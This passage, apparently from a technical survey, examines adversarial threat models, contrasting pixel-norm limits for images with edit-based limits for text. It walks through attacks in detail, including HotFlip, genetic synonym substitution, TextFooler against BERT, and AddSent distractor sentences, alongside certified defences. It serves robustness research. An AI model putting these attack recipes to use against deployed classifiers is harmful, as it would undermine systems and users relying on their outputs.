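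Ordinary test scores don't reveal this problem because MNIST digits are centred and tidy. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting the pixels brighter than 0.5. The count is of little use for recognising handwritten digits in general, but in MNIST it helps to identify an 8, and it remains useful under L∞ changes of 0.4. A network can therefore score well using features that don't define the digit. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data improved agreement with people, though networks trained against large changes still did worse than an ordinary one.

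Lowering ε avoids these mistakes but leaves others. Let ε* be the distance from a picture to the nearest one that people would label differently. If ε is larger than ε*, the defender is training the network to get that neighbour wrong. If ε is smaller, the network may still fail on harmless changes further out, such as the one-pixel shift. Only a better distance could remove the conflict, and Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned if every picture is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. With such a distance and one labelled example of each class, anyone could classify every new picture correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. This condition is very demanding, and an imperfect distance could still be better than a norm.

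### Limits that everyone can see

On the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale, the MNIST limit of 0.3 lets each pixel change by up to 76 steps, which is plainly visible. Gilmer and colleagues noted in 2018 that most of the recent work used perturbations large enough to perceive. Such limits can only be meant to preserve the picture's content, so it is fair to test a defence on other changes that preserve it.

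Gilmer and colleagues defeated the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with a background attack and a line attack. In the background attack, the attacker could change any pixel more than two steps away from the bright strokes of the digit. The line attack used no knowledge of the network's parameters, design or training data. The background changes were so large that a norm ball big enough to contain them would also contain other digits, so training on larger balls can't fix the problem.

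Both attacks are consistent with the network's L∞ result, but they show that a network can resist one kind of visible change and fail on others that leave the digit just as easy to read.

### Viewing time and the question asked

What people notice in a picture depends partly on how long they look. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. An attack on ten networks had altered the photographs to favour the wrong label, changing pixels by up to 32 brightness steps, enough to be visible on the screen.

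Viewers made more mistakes on these pictures than on unaltered ones or ones with the same perturbation added upside down, so the loss of picture quality does not fully explain the effect. In another test, where neither label was right, viewers chose the attack's target label more than half the time. With unlimited time, people generally still saw the original object.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. With changes of at most 2 steps out of 255, people picked the version altered towards "cat" on 52% of trials, a small but statistically reliable difference from the 50% expected by guessing. A network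 not used to build the attack picked that version 85.3% of the time. When people had to name the object in a single picture, they made few errors even with changes of 16 steps.

The same small change can therefore go unnoticed in one task and affect people's answers in another, so no single ε separates the changes people notice from those they don't. The experiments don't show that people and networks see alike. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement between people and networks on adversarial images, and that agreement fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answer options.

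### Replacing the norm

One reply is to keep a limit but choose a better distance. SSIM is an obvious candidate because it was designed to follow human judgements of picture quality. Sharif and colleagues found that it also rates some similar pictures as unlike and some different pictures as alike. It gave the horse picture and its slightly rotated and shifted copy a score of only 0.36, where 1 means identical. It gave 0.89 to two pictures of different animals, but 0.77 to one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it.

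Learned perceptual distances compare the values a trained network computes from two pictures, rather than the pixels themselves. LPIPS, which Richard Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, also uses people's judgements of similarity to set the weight of each value. These distances can capture patterns that a pixel-by-pixel sum misses. But adversarial examples exist because pictures that look the same can produce very different values inside a network, so an attacker may be able to fool the distance as well as the classifier.

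Researchers can instead ask people to judge the pictures. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) guided the search for an attack with only a few rounds of human preferences. Brown and colleagues proposed a contest with no distance limit, in which attackers could submit any picture that human judges unanimously called a bird or a bicycle. The defender's model could decline to answer, but a single confident mistake would defeat it. Using human judges measures what researchers care about, but it gives up the automatic labelling that made norm balls attractive.

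Another approach is to train against several kinds of change, such as small pixel changes and small rotations. This covers more of the pictures that look like the original. Sharif and colleagues point out that it does not help with sufficiency, because the enlarged set still contains every picture in the norm ball whose label has changed. The kinds of training can also conflict, and *TaFD* describes resistance to fine pixel changes and resistance to broad changes of shape or colour as competing goals.

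### Does robustness carry over?

Defenders of norms can accept these mismatches but argue that they matter little. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) acknowledged that norms need not match perceived size but called the choice "a fairly technical point of little importance in practice". Jacobsen and colleagues, despite their criticism, still consider Lp robustness a useful benchmark task. This defence is strongest if networks that resist one kind of change also resist others.

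The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains that raising a network's robustness to worst-case L2 changes provably raises its robustness to random noise, but that there is no such guarantee for changes the norm measures badly.

Recent results suggest that a defence tuned on one norm can also work against others. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tested defences that use a generative model to clean a picture before classifying it. Its best version was tuned only on L∞ attacks, yet on CIFAR-10 it kept 65.11% accuracy under L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes, and 73.57% under L2 attacks. But all three norms still limit changes pixel by pixel. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark for robustness to changes not used in training, includes 23 kinds of perturbation, 12 of which are attacks under Lp norms. A good average on such a benchmark could hide a weakness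 to rotations or colour changes.

Robustness can be narrow even within one norm. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that networks trained for one size of change perform substantially worse against changes of other sizes. For changes not defined by a norm, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that networks trained on pictures partly covered by geometric shapes also became more resistant to other changes of structure, but not to changes of colour.

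## How changing or adding words differs from changing pixels

Lp norms are an imperfect measure of how different two images look to people, but if the limit on the norm is small enough, the altered images usually keep the original's label. No single limit ensures this for sentences, and attackers and defenders broadly agree that this is because of how text is built.

### No step smaller than a token

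The original argument for the L∞ limit relied on the precision of image files, which discard very small differences in brightness. Text has no such threshold, because a text file stores every letter exactly and there are no intermediate values between "good" and "great". The smallest change an attacker can make to a sentence is to one token, and the model receives that change in full.

Token numbers don't provide smaller steps either. A program numbers the tokens in its list, so "good" might be token 812, "goose" token 813 and "great" token 9,406. Reordering the list could change every number without changing the language, so the difference between two token numbers means nothing.

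To avoid suggesting an order, programs often write each token as a one-hot vector. This is a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, all of them 0 except for a single 1. With a vocabulary of four words, the vectors could be:

- good: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- great: (0, 1, 0, 0)
- bad: (0, 0, 1, 0)
- piano: (0, 0, 0, 1)

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, an attack on text classifiers, write each swap as a perturbation with −1 at the old token and +1 at the new one. Changing "good" to "great" gives (−1, 1, 0, 0), and changing "good" to "bad" gives (−1, 0, 1, 0). If an attacker makes k substitutions in a sentence, the whole perturbation δ contains k entries of −1, k entries of +1, and zeros everywhere else. Its sizes are therefore

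$$\|\delta\|_0 = 2k, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{2k}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = 1$$

A norm depends on the sizes of the entries and not on which tokens they belong to, so changing "good" to "bad" or "piano" has the same norm as changing it to "great".

When words are encoded as one-hot vectors, raising ε also no longer expands the set of allowed inputs gradually. An L∞ ball contains only the original sentence when ε is below 1, and every sentence of the same length when ε is 1. An L2 ball contains only the original sentence until ε reaches √2, when it also includes every sentence that differs by one substituted word.

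Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) described a related difficulty in a paper on predicting the next word. When each variable can take many values, most training examples are almost as far apart as possible in Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences differ. Changing any one variable may also drastically change the value of the function the model must learn.

Coarse steps also make robustness harder to prove. Interval bound propagation, a common way to certify image classifiers, gives each input number a lower and an upper limit and computes, layer by layer, the resulting limits on the output. This suits an L∞ ball, which is a range for each pixel. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) shows that the method fails when an attacker may replace any one token in a sentence. Any position could change, so the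 range at every position has to cover the embeddings of the whole vocabulary. Separate ranges cannot express the condition that only one position changes, so the resulting set includes every sentence of the same length, and no useful classifier gives all of those the same label. Researchers who use this method have mostly avoided the problem by allowing only replacements from a short list of synonyms.

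### One added word can move all the others

Image classifiers take images of a fixed size, so each pixel in the attacker's version corresponds to one in the original. Sentences vary in length, and many edits change it. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) describes a common workaround, which is to set a maximum length and fill unused positions with zero vectors. This lets a program subtract one sentence from another, but the results are odd.

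Adding "honestly" to the front of "the film was good", padded to five positions, changes all five positions. Position 1 changes from "the" to "honestly", position 2 from "film" to "the", and so on. Position 5, which was empty, now holds "good". The first four positions each add 2 to the sum of squares and the last adds 1, so the L2 distance is √9, or 3.

Edit distance avoids this by lining the sentences up before comparing them. The program starts with the first word of each. If they match, it moves on to the next pair. If they differ, it tries a substitution, an insertion and a deletion, counts each as one edit, and keeps the option that leads to the fewest edits in total. Here it inserts "honestly" and every remaining word matches, so the distance is 1.

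| Altered version of "the film was good" | Positions that differ | L2 distance | Edit distance in words | Original opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the film was great | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | Kept |
| the film was bad | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | Reversed |
| the film was not good | 2 | 1.73 | 1 | Reversed |
| my dentist hates jazz | 4 | 2.83 | 4 | Gone |
| honestly the film was good | 5 | 3.00 | 1 | Kept |

Adding "honestly" is a larger change in L2 distance than switching to a sentence about a dentist. Edit distance corrects that, but it rates the other four versions as equally far from the original, even though two keep its opinion and two reverse it.

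Inserting a word shifts every word after it, so the L2 distance can be large even when the edit is small, just as it can be when a photograph moves sideways by one pixel. Researchers can leave shifts out of an image threat model and still study a clear problem, but leaving insertions out of a text threat model excludes one of the most common ways to edit a sentence. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, most earlier proofs of robustness for text covered only replacements because interval bounds assume an input of fixed length.

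Their own method handles insertions and deletions by using a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a function's output can change for each unit of change in its input. Researchers usually define that constant with Lp norms over real numbers, and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that this definition does not directly apply to text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues define it with edit distance instead. If g is the correct label's lead over a rival label and G is the most that one edit can reduce that lead, the rival cannot overtake within

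$$\left\lfloor \frac{g}{G} \right\rfloor$$

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. With a lead of 1.7 and a constant of 1, the classifier is safe against one edit, and the remaining 0.7 adds nothing. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on these methods, points out that the certified radius for text is a number of edits and not a continuous ε.

On a collection of news stories labeled by topic, the method certified a correct label for 38.80% of test items against one character edit and 13.93% against two. There is no possible limit between one edit and two. Part of the drop may come from the method, since this kind of proof can fail to establish robustness that a classifier has.

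### The smallest edit can reverse the meaning

Adding one word to "the film was good" gives "the film was not good", which any reader would give the opposite label. So for the original sentence, ε*, the distance to the nearest input that people would label differently, is 1 edit, the smallest possible nonzero distance. A limit below 1 prevents the attacker from changing anything, but a limit of 1 already allows sentences with the opposite meaning. If a defender trained the classifier to give every sentence within one edit the original's label, it would learn to label "the film was not good" as positive.

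Counting characters instead of words doesn't help, because changing one letter can reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "The film is now good" becomes "The film is not good". Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed their attack to change a character only if the result was not a word in the vocabulary, because swapping one real word for another is more likely to alter the meaning. The attack could therefore change "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto's centenary, which caused the classifier to move the story from world news to science and technology with 95% confidence. The rule would forbid changing "now" to "not", although both edits have a distance of 1.

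Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) explain in *Elephant in the Room* that attacks are harder to evaluate on text than on images. A picture that looks like the original almost always keeps its label and still makes sense, so a visual comparison is enough. With text, researchers have to check separately whether the new version resembles the original, reads naturally and keeps its label. Without the label check, replacing "amazing" with "awful" could count as a successful attack on a sentiment classifier, even though the classifier would be right to change its answer. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) note in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* that many text attacks borrowed the assumption that the label stays the same from image research, and that it often fails for the sentences these attacks produce.

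The problem is worst in short texts, where the label depends on a few words. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) attacked a classifier of film reviews, using a dataset whose reviews average 229 words. Changing one word seldom changes how a reader judges a review of that length, or the topic of a news story. Small edit limits can therefore be reasonable for some tasks. But a limit that is safe for a long review may be unsafe for a short one, and someone has to read the text to find out.

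### Gradients point between words

In an image attack, a small step along the gradient always produces another image. As Alzantot and colleagues point out, an attacker cannot compute a gradient with respect to words, because words are discrete. The attacker can compute one with respect to the vectors that represent words, but a step along it usually ends at a vector that represents no word.

The fast gradient sign method shows the problem. Suppose the attacker wants to change "good", (1, 0, 0, 0), and the gradient is negative for "good" and "bad" and positive for "great" and "piano". With ε at 0.1, the step gives (0.9, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which does not represent any word. The nearest one-hot vector is still "good", as it is for any ε below 0.5. With ε at 0.6, the step gives (0.4, 0.6, −0.6, 0.6). "Great" and "piano" tie because the method moves every entry by the same amount, so the attacker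 has no way to choose between them.

An attacker can shift a word's embedding and then replace the word with the one whose embedding is nearest to the shifted point. Xu and colleagues tested two attacks that do this with the fast gradient method and found that they tended to produce incoherent text.

Gradients can still show an attacker where to look. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a single gradient calculation to estimate the effect of every possible swap. If J is the model's error, the estimated effect of replacing token a with token b at position i is

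$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

where the superscripts pick out the entries for the two tokens in the one-hot vector at position i. The figure is only an estimate, because a gradient describes what happens over very small steps and a swap is a jump of length √2. An attacker can use these estimates to decide which edits to try first, and most text attacks search through edits in some such way.

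An attacker has many possible edits to search. In a ten-word sentence with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, each word can change into 49,999 others, which gives 499,990 single substitutions. A new word can go into any of eleven positions, which gives 550,000 insertions. Ten of these are duplicates, because inserting a copy of a word before or after the original produces the same sentence, so 549,990 distinct insertions remain. If the attacker may make two substitutions, there are about 112 billion possibilities.

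These numbers are small compared with those for images. With changes of up to 8 brightness steps, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 values, so a ball can contain about 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures. Gradient attacks often find an error among them in a few steps because small movements in the same direction tend to have similar effects. An attacker choosing from a list of words cannot make such small movements. However, a defender can sometimes check the whole list, which would be impossible for an image ball. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe an earlier proof method that runs part of the model once for every permitted single replacement, which can mean tens of thousands of runs for one text.

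A text attacker may also be limited to changing a handful of words, whereas the linear explanation of image attacks relies on tiny changes adding up over many thousands of pixels. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) suggests why a handful can be enough. When the vocabulary is large compared with the training data, many words happen to occur mostly with one label, and the classifier learns these chance associations. An attacker can then replace a word with a synonym that the classifier associates with the wrong label. Replacing about 10% of the words in Yelp reviews reduced one network's accuracy from 94.70% to 33.19%, while random corruption reduced it only to 94.5%. Text classifiers, like image classifiers, can therefore withstand random changes and still fail on adversarial ones.

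### Adding a sentence that everyone can see

Readers can see ordinary edits to text. Some characters do not show on a screen, and a hurried reader may miss a typo, but someone who compares the original and edited versions will normally find the difference. Zhang and colleagues note that a spelling or grammar checker could also detect or correct an edit before it reaches the model. Morris and colleagues ask what an adversarial example in text can be if indistinguishable changes are impossible.

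Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had already built an attack that makes no attempt to hide the change. They attacked systems that read a Wikipedia paragraph and a question, then pick out the words in the paragraph that answer it. The obvious counterpart of a small pixel change would have been a paraphrase, but most edits to a sentence change its meaning, and programs could not paraphrase reliably. Jia and Liang therefore left the paragraph and the question as they were and added a sentence at the end. Their main method, AddSent, has four steps:

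1. Change the question so that it asks about something else. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign television.
2. Pick a fake answer of the same grammatical or semantic type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
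4. Pay people to correct the grammar, and pay others to reject any sentence that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer.

The attack tries each approved sentence on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A simpler version adds a randomly chosen approved sentence without using the model. The scores below are F1 scores, which measure how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer, where 100 is a perfect match.

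| Paragraph | Average F1 of 16 systems | F1 of people |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| With a random approved sentence | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| With the approved sentence that gives the worst answer | 36.4 | 79.5 |

The added sentences misled people less than their score of 79.5 suggests. Each question had up to five altered versions and only the worst answer counted, so ordinary slips lowered the score. When people went wrong on a question they had previously answered correctly, they took their answer from the added sentence 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the sentences that had fooled one system and found only one that a reader could take as an answer to the question.

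In one of Jia and Liang's examples, the question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The system correctly answered "John Elway", but switched to "Jeff Dean" after the attack added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." This sentence adds eleven words without changing the correct answer. Replacing "John Elway" with "Jeff Dean" in the original paragraph takes only two substitutions but does change the correct answer. An edit limit loose enough to allow the first change would also allow the second. Jia and Liang relied on rules for writing the sentence and on people to check it, whereas an image researcher would have relied on distance.

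The added text need not make sense. Another version of the attack searches for ten English words in any order, and it cut the average F1 of the four main systems from 75.7 to 6.7. A reader would notice the resulting gibberish at once, but none of the 100 successful strings that Jia and Liang checked contradicted the correct answer.

Training on attacked paragraphs gave limited protection. One system's F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4 after retraining. When Jia and Liang then put the extra sentence at the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained system scored 39.2 and the original scored 34.3. The retrained system seemed to have learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. All these systems date from 2017 or earlier, so their scores don't indicate how current language models would perform.

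Jia and Liang describe the failure as the reverse of the usual one for images. An image network that relabels a panda as a gibbon after a meaningless change to the pixels is oversensitive. The reading systems were overstable, because they failed to distinguish phrases with different meanings, such as "Super Bowl XXXIII" and "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Image networks can also be overstable. For example, the robust digit classifiers kept their answer after the digit had changed.

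Adding one word to a sentence may or may not change its correct label, so a classifier can err either by changing its answer or by keeping it. A good sentiment classifier should keep its answer when someone adds "honestly" and change it when someone adds "not". A test that required the same answer for every sentence within one edit would penalise that classifier and give a perfect score to one that ignored both words. Wang and colleagues describe a second kind of test, in which researchers make a small edit that changes the correct label and check that the model's answer changes to match. They recommend using it alongside tests where the label stays the same.

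### Pixels are discrete too

Discreteness alone does not explain why Lp-norm threat models don't carry over to text, because ordinary image files are also discrete, with only 256 brightness levels. Surveys still often list the contrast between continuous images and discrete text first among the differences.

Pixel values must be whole numbers, but this affects image attacks only slightly. Carlini and Wagner treat pixel values as continuous while searching for an attack, then round each one to the nearest whole number. Rounding moves a value by at most half a brightness step, but their perturbations were so small that this sometimes weakened an attack. They could then repair the attack by adjusting one pixel value at a time, which never failed. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) tested the repair on handwritten digits and found that it significantly raised the success rate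 without making the changes larger. The paper still recommends counting an attack as successful only if it works on an image with whole-number values.

Rounding works because pixel values are closely spaced and in a meaningful order. Level 121 is slightly brighter than level 120, so a classifier will usually treat the two alike. If the 256 numbers were reassigned to brightness levels at random, images would be just as discrete, but moving from 120 to 121 might turn dark grey into white, and an L∞ limit on the new numbers would no longer keep two pictures looking similar. Token numbers already have this problem, because tokens with neighbouring numbers need not be similar in meaning.

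Embeddings provide a measure of distance between words by giving words with similar uses similar vectors, but words that are close together do not reliably have similar meanings. Jia and Liang changed the facts in a question by replacing words with their nearest neighbours, such as ABC with NBC. Alzantot and colleagues wanted nearby words that preserved meaning, and they first had to adjust the vectors so that a word's neighbours would be its synonyms.

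Pixels differ from words even when they can take only a few values. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) studies defences that reduce the number of brightness levels, and finds that simple rounding to a few fixed levels does not work. In the extreme case, every pixel is either black or white, so any change has an L∞ size of 1 and changing k pixels has an L2 size of √k, much as with one-hot vectors. But switching one of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit hardly ever changes which digit people read, because each pixel carries so little of the content, whereas a single word can carry most of the content of a sentence.

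Some discrete inputs have a reliable rule for harmless changes. DNA is a sequence of four chemical letters, which cells read in groups of three called codons. Several codons can code for the same building block of a protein, so biologists know which swaps leave the protein unchanged. Kuleshov and colleagues used this to define the distance between two sequences as zero if they code for the same protein and infinity otherwise. Attacks that stayed at distance zero cut one network's accuracy at recognising mouse genes from 94.6% to 8.9%. English has no such rule, because whether one word can replace another depends on the sentence. "Great" can replace "good" in a film review, but not in the phrase "in good faith".

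## Defining a sentence's neighbours by the edits allowed

Researchers can keep most of the image framework for text if they replace the norm ball with a finite set of sentences. They list the edits an attacker may make, and a sentence's neighbours are all the sentences those edits can produce. The training objective of Mądry and colleagues needs only some set S to search for the worst case, so the formula is the same whether S contains images within a given distance of the original or sentences produced by the allowed edits.

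Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, define such a set exactly. Each word xᵢ of a sentence x has a substitution set S(x, i), which lists the words that may stand in its place and includes xᵢ itself. The permitted versions of the sentence are

$$B(x) = \{\tilde{x} : \tilde{x}_i \in S(x, i) \text{ for every } i\}$$

They compare this rule to an L∞ limit, because the attacker may change every word, but each only a little. A limit on edit distance is closer to L0, since it allows a few changes of any size.

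Like a norm ball, a set of allowed edits lets researchers score a model without collecting new labels and run the same attack on different models. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library, represents published attacks as lists of components with numerical settings. Above all, an exact set makes it possible to prove that no allowed edit changes a model's answer.

### Character flips

HotFlip, the attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues, can change up to 10% of the characters in a text. It ranks possible flips by a gradient estimate of how much each would raise the model's error, because testing every flip on the model would be slow. A 200-character story written in an alphabet of 70 symbols has 13,800 possible single flips, and each would need its own run. Suppose that at some position the gradient of the error is 0.2 for the current letter "d", 1.5 for "P" and 0.4 for "n". Changing "d" to "P" should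 raise the error by about 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, and changing it to "n" by only about 0.2, so HotFlip ranks "P" higher.

HotFlip also treats insertions and deletions as flips. Inserting a letter counts as a flip at that position and at each later position in the word, because the remaining letters move along. To compare edits with different numbers of flips, HotFlip divides each estimate by √(2N), where N is the number of flips.

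The gradient changes with each edit, so HotFlip recalculates it every time. It uses beam search, keeping the ten most promising sequences of edits at every step and extending each of them. On news stories, it made a classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence more than 90% of the time. With the threshold lowered to 50% confidence, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters.

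Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) allow fewer flips in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. To imitate typing errors, they let each character change only to one neighbouring key on an American keyboard. Even so, one film-review sentence in their test set has 1,436,026 versions with up to three flips.

### Lists of substitute words

Most attacks that replace whole words build the list of allowed substitutes from word vectors. Alzantot and colleagues use vectors adjusted by counter-fitting, which moves synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. They take a word's eight nearest neighbours and drop any that are more than 0.5 away. A language model then ranks the remaining words by how well they fit the surrounding text, and the attack keeps the best four.

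A genetic algorithm searches these lists. It starts with 60 versions of the text, each with one substitution. The versions that come closest to fooling the model are the most likely to become parents. A child takes each word at random from one of its two parents, and the algorithm then makes one more substitution in it. Within 20 rounds, this fooled a classifier of film reviews on 97% of the reviews it had labelled correctly, changing 14.7% of the words on average. Repeatedly making the best available substitution in a single version succeeded on 52%. In one case, the classifier changed its label for a review from negative to positive after the attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific", "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters", among other changes.

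Because the attack looks up neighbours for the current version of the text, this procedure does not quite define a fixed set. One substitution can allow or rule out others, and a word can change several times and drift from its original meaning. Jia and colleagues kept the lists of neighbours fixed by computing them from the original sentence and banning repeated substitutions.

They also found that if a defender treated every word as interchangeable with its neighbours, its neighbours' neighbours and so on, 19,122 words in a vocabulary of 50,000 would end up in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

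### How TextFooler works

TextFooler, from Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, became a standard word-substitution attack. It needs only the model's output probabilities.

1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the probability of the correct label falls. If it drops from 0.92 to 0.55 without "contrived", the importance of "contrived" is 0.37. When a deletion changes the label, add the rise in the new label's probability. Rank the words by importance, leaving out function words such as "the".
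2. Take the most important word and find up to 50 words whose counter-fitted vectors have a cosine similarity with it of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and equals 1 when they are the same.)
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence. Discard it if the Universal Sentence Encoder, a program that turns sentences into vectors, rates the new sentence's similarity below a threshold.
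5. If any remaining candidate changes the label, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise, use the one that most reduces the model's confidence and return to step 2 with the next word.

One review in the test data reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier's prediction changed from negative to positive.

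Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on five kinds of text.

| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| Film reviews, full length | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| News stories by topic | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
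| Real and fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% |

The ranking matters a great deal. When the researchers changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy on one-sentence reviews fell only to 68.3%.

### Proving robustness with boxes

A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, even when the permitted set is finite. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier of film-review sentences on changes made by the HotFlip attack, with up to three keyboard errors allowed. Its accuracy was then 74.9% against HotFlip, but only 25.8% when they tried every permitted version of each sentence. For example, HotFlip missed that changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" changed a model's answer.

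Checking every version soon becomes impossible. If each word in a ten-word sentence can be kept or replaced with one of eight substitutes, there are 9¹⁰ versions, or about 3.5 billion. For the film reviews that Jia and colleagues used, the median number of versions per review is 10³¹.

Interval bound propagation avoids this by enclosing each word's permitted vectors in a box that runs from the smallest to the largest value in each coordinate. For example, suppose the attacker may replace "good" with "great" or "fine", and a single linear layer turns a word's two-dimensional vector (a, b) into a score, with positive scores meaning a favourable review. The table shows two possible layers.

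| Point | a | b | Layer 1: 2a − b | Layer 2: 2a − 2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| great | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| fine | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Worst corner of the box | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The box covers values of a from 0.7 to 1.5 and of b from 0.2 to 0.9. A layer's score is lowest when every coordinate with a positive weight takes its smallest value and every coordinate with a negative weight takes its largest. For layer 1 the lowest score is 2 × 0.7 − 0.9 = 0.5, so no permitted word can make the score negative. For layer 2 it is −0.4, so the proof fails, although all three words score at least 1.0. The box includes vectors that belong to no word, such as (0.7, 0.9).

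If a sentence's score is the sum of its words' scores, its lowest possible score is the sum of the lowest scores in each word's box. A program can therefore cover all 3.5 billion versions of the ten-word sentence by looking up 90 vectors. In a deeper network, each layer's ranges form the next layer's box, which can include more points that no real sentence reaches, so the final range may be much too wide.

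Jia and colleagues reduced this problem by training networks to keep the bounds tight. Their training objective combines the ordinary error with the largest error that the bounds allow. They also let the network transform the word vectors before drawing the boxes, so that each box fits its words more closely. Without that step, they could certify at most 52.2% of reviews. The next table gives their results for a convolutional network on 1,000 film reviews.

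| Training | Accuracy under the genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With random permitted substitutions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| To tighten the bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The network's true accuracy against the worst permitted substitutions must lie between the two figures in each row. For the last network, the figures are less than a percentage point apart, a far more precise estimate than an attack alone could give. The certificates took 5 seconds to compute, while the genetic attack took over 3 hours. The drawback is that accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%.

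The boxes allow every word to change at once, which is too loose if the attacker may make only two or three substitutions. Huang and colleagues use a tighter shape for that case. They take the vectors of all sentences one permitted substitution away from the original and move each point to δ times its distance from the original, where δ is the number of substitutions allowed. The shape whose corners are these points and the original contains every sentence within the limit. They compute the first layer's range from the corners and use ordinary boxes for the later layers. The network they trained this way had 73.1% accuracy under both HotFlip and a full search, but its accuracy on unaltered sentences was 74.2%, compared with 79.8% after ordinary training.

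These results come from small networks. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), interval bounds widen exponentially with depth and are useless for BERT. The paper's method for certifying robustness to word substitutions reached 76.45% on film reviews and 90.58% on Yelp reviews.

### Certifying edit distance by deleting words

None of these guarantees covers inserting a word. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used a Lipschitz constant to guarantee robustness to insertions and deletions, but only for convolutional networks. Randomised deletion works with any classifier. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced it for sequences in general and applied it to malware detection. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended it to text classification with any number of labels.

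The defender deletes each word with a fixed probability p, classifies what is left, repeats this thousands of times, and returns the most common label. Although the defence only deletes words, it also protects against insertions and substitutions. If an attacker replaces one word, any set of random deletions that removes that word leaves the same words in the original and altered texts.

This gives a simple bound. The deletions remove all r replaced words with probability pʳ. At worst, every other case goes against the correct answer, which costs the top label at most 1 − pʳ of its share and gives a rival at most the same amount. If μ₁ is the top label's share and μ₂ is the runner-up's, the answer cannot change as long as

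$$\mu_1 - (1 - p^r) \ge \mu_2 + (1 - p^r), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p^r \ge 1 - \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{2}$$

Substitutions are the hardest edits to cover, so the same r holds for any mixture of substitutions, insertions and deletions. With p = 0.9 and shares of 95% and 5%, pʳ must be at least 0.55. Since 0.9⁵ is 0.59 and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, the text is safe against any five edits. The defender estimates the shares from samples, so the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, here 95%.

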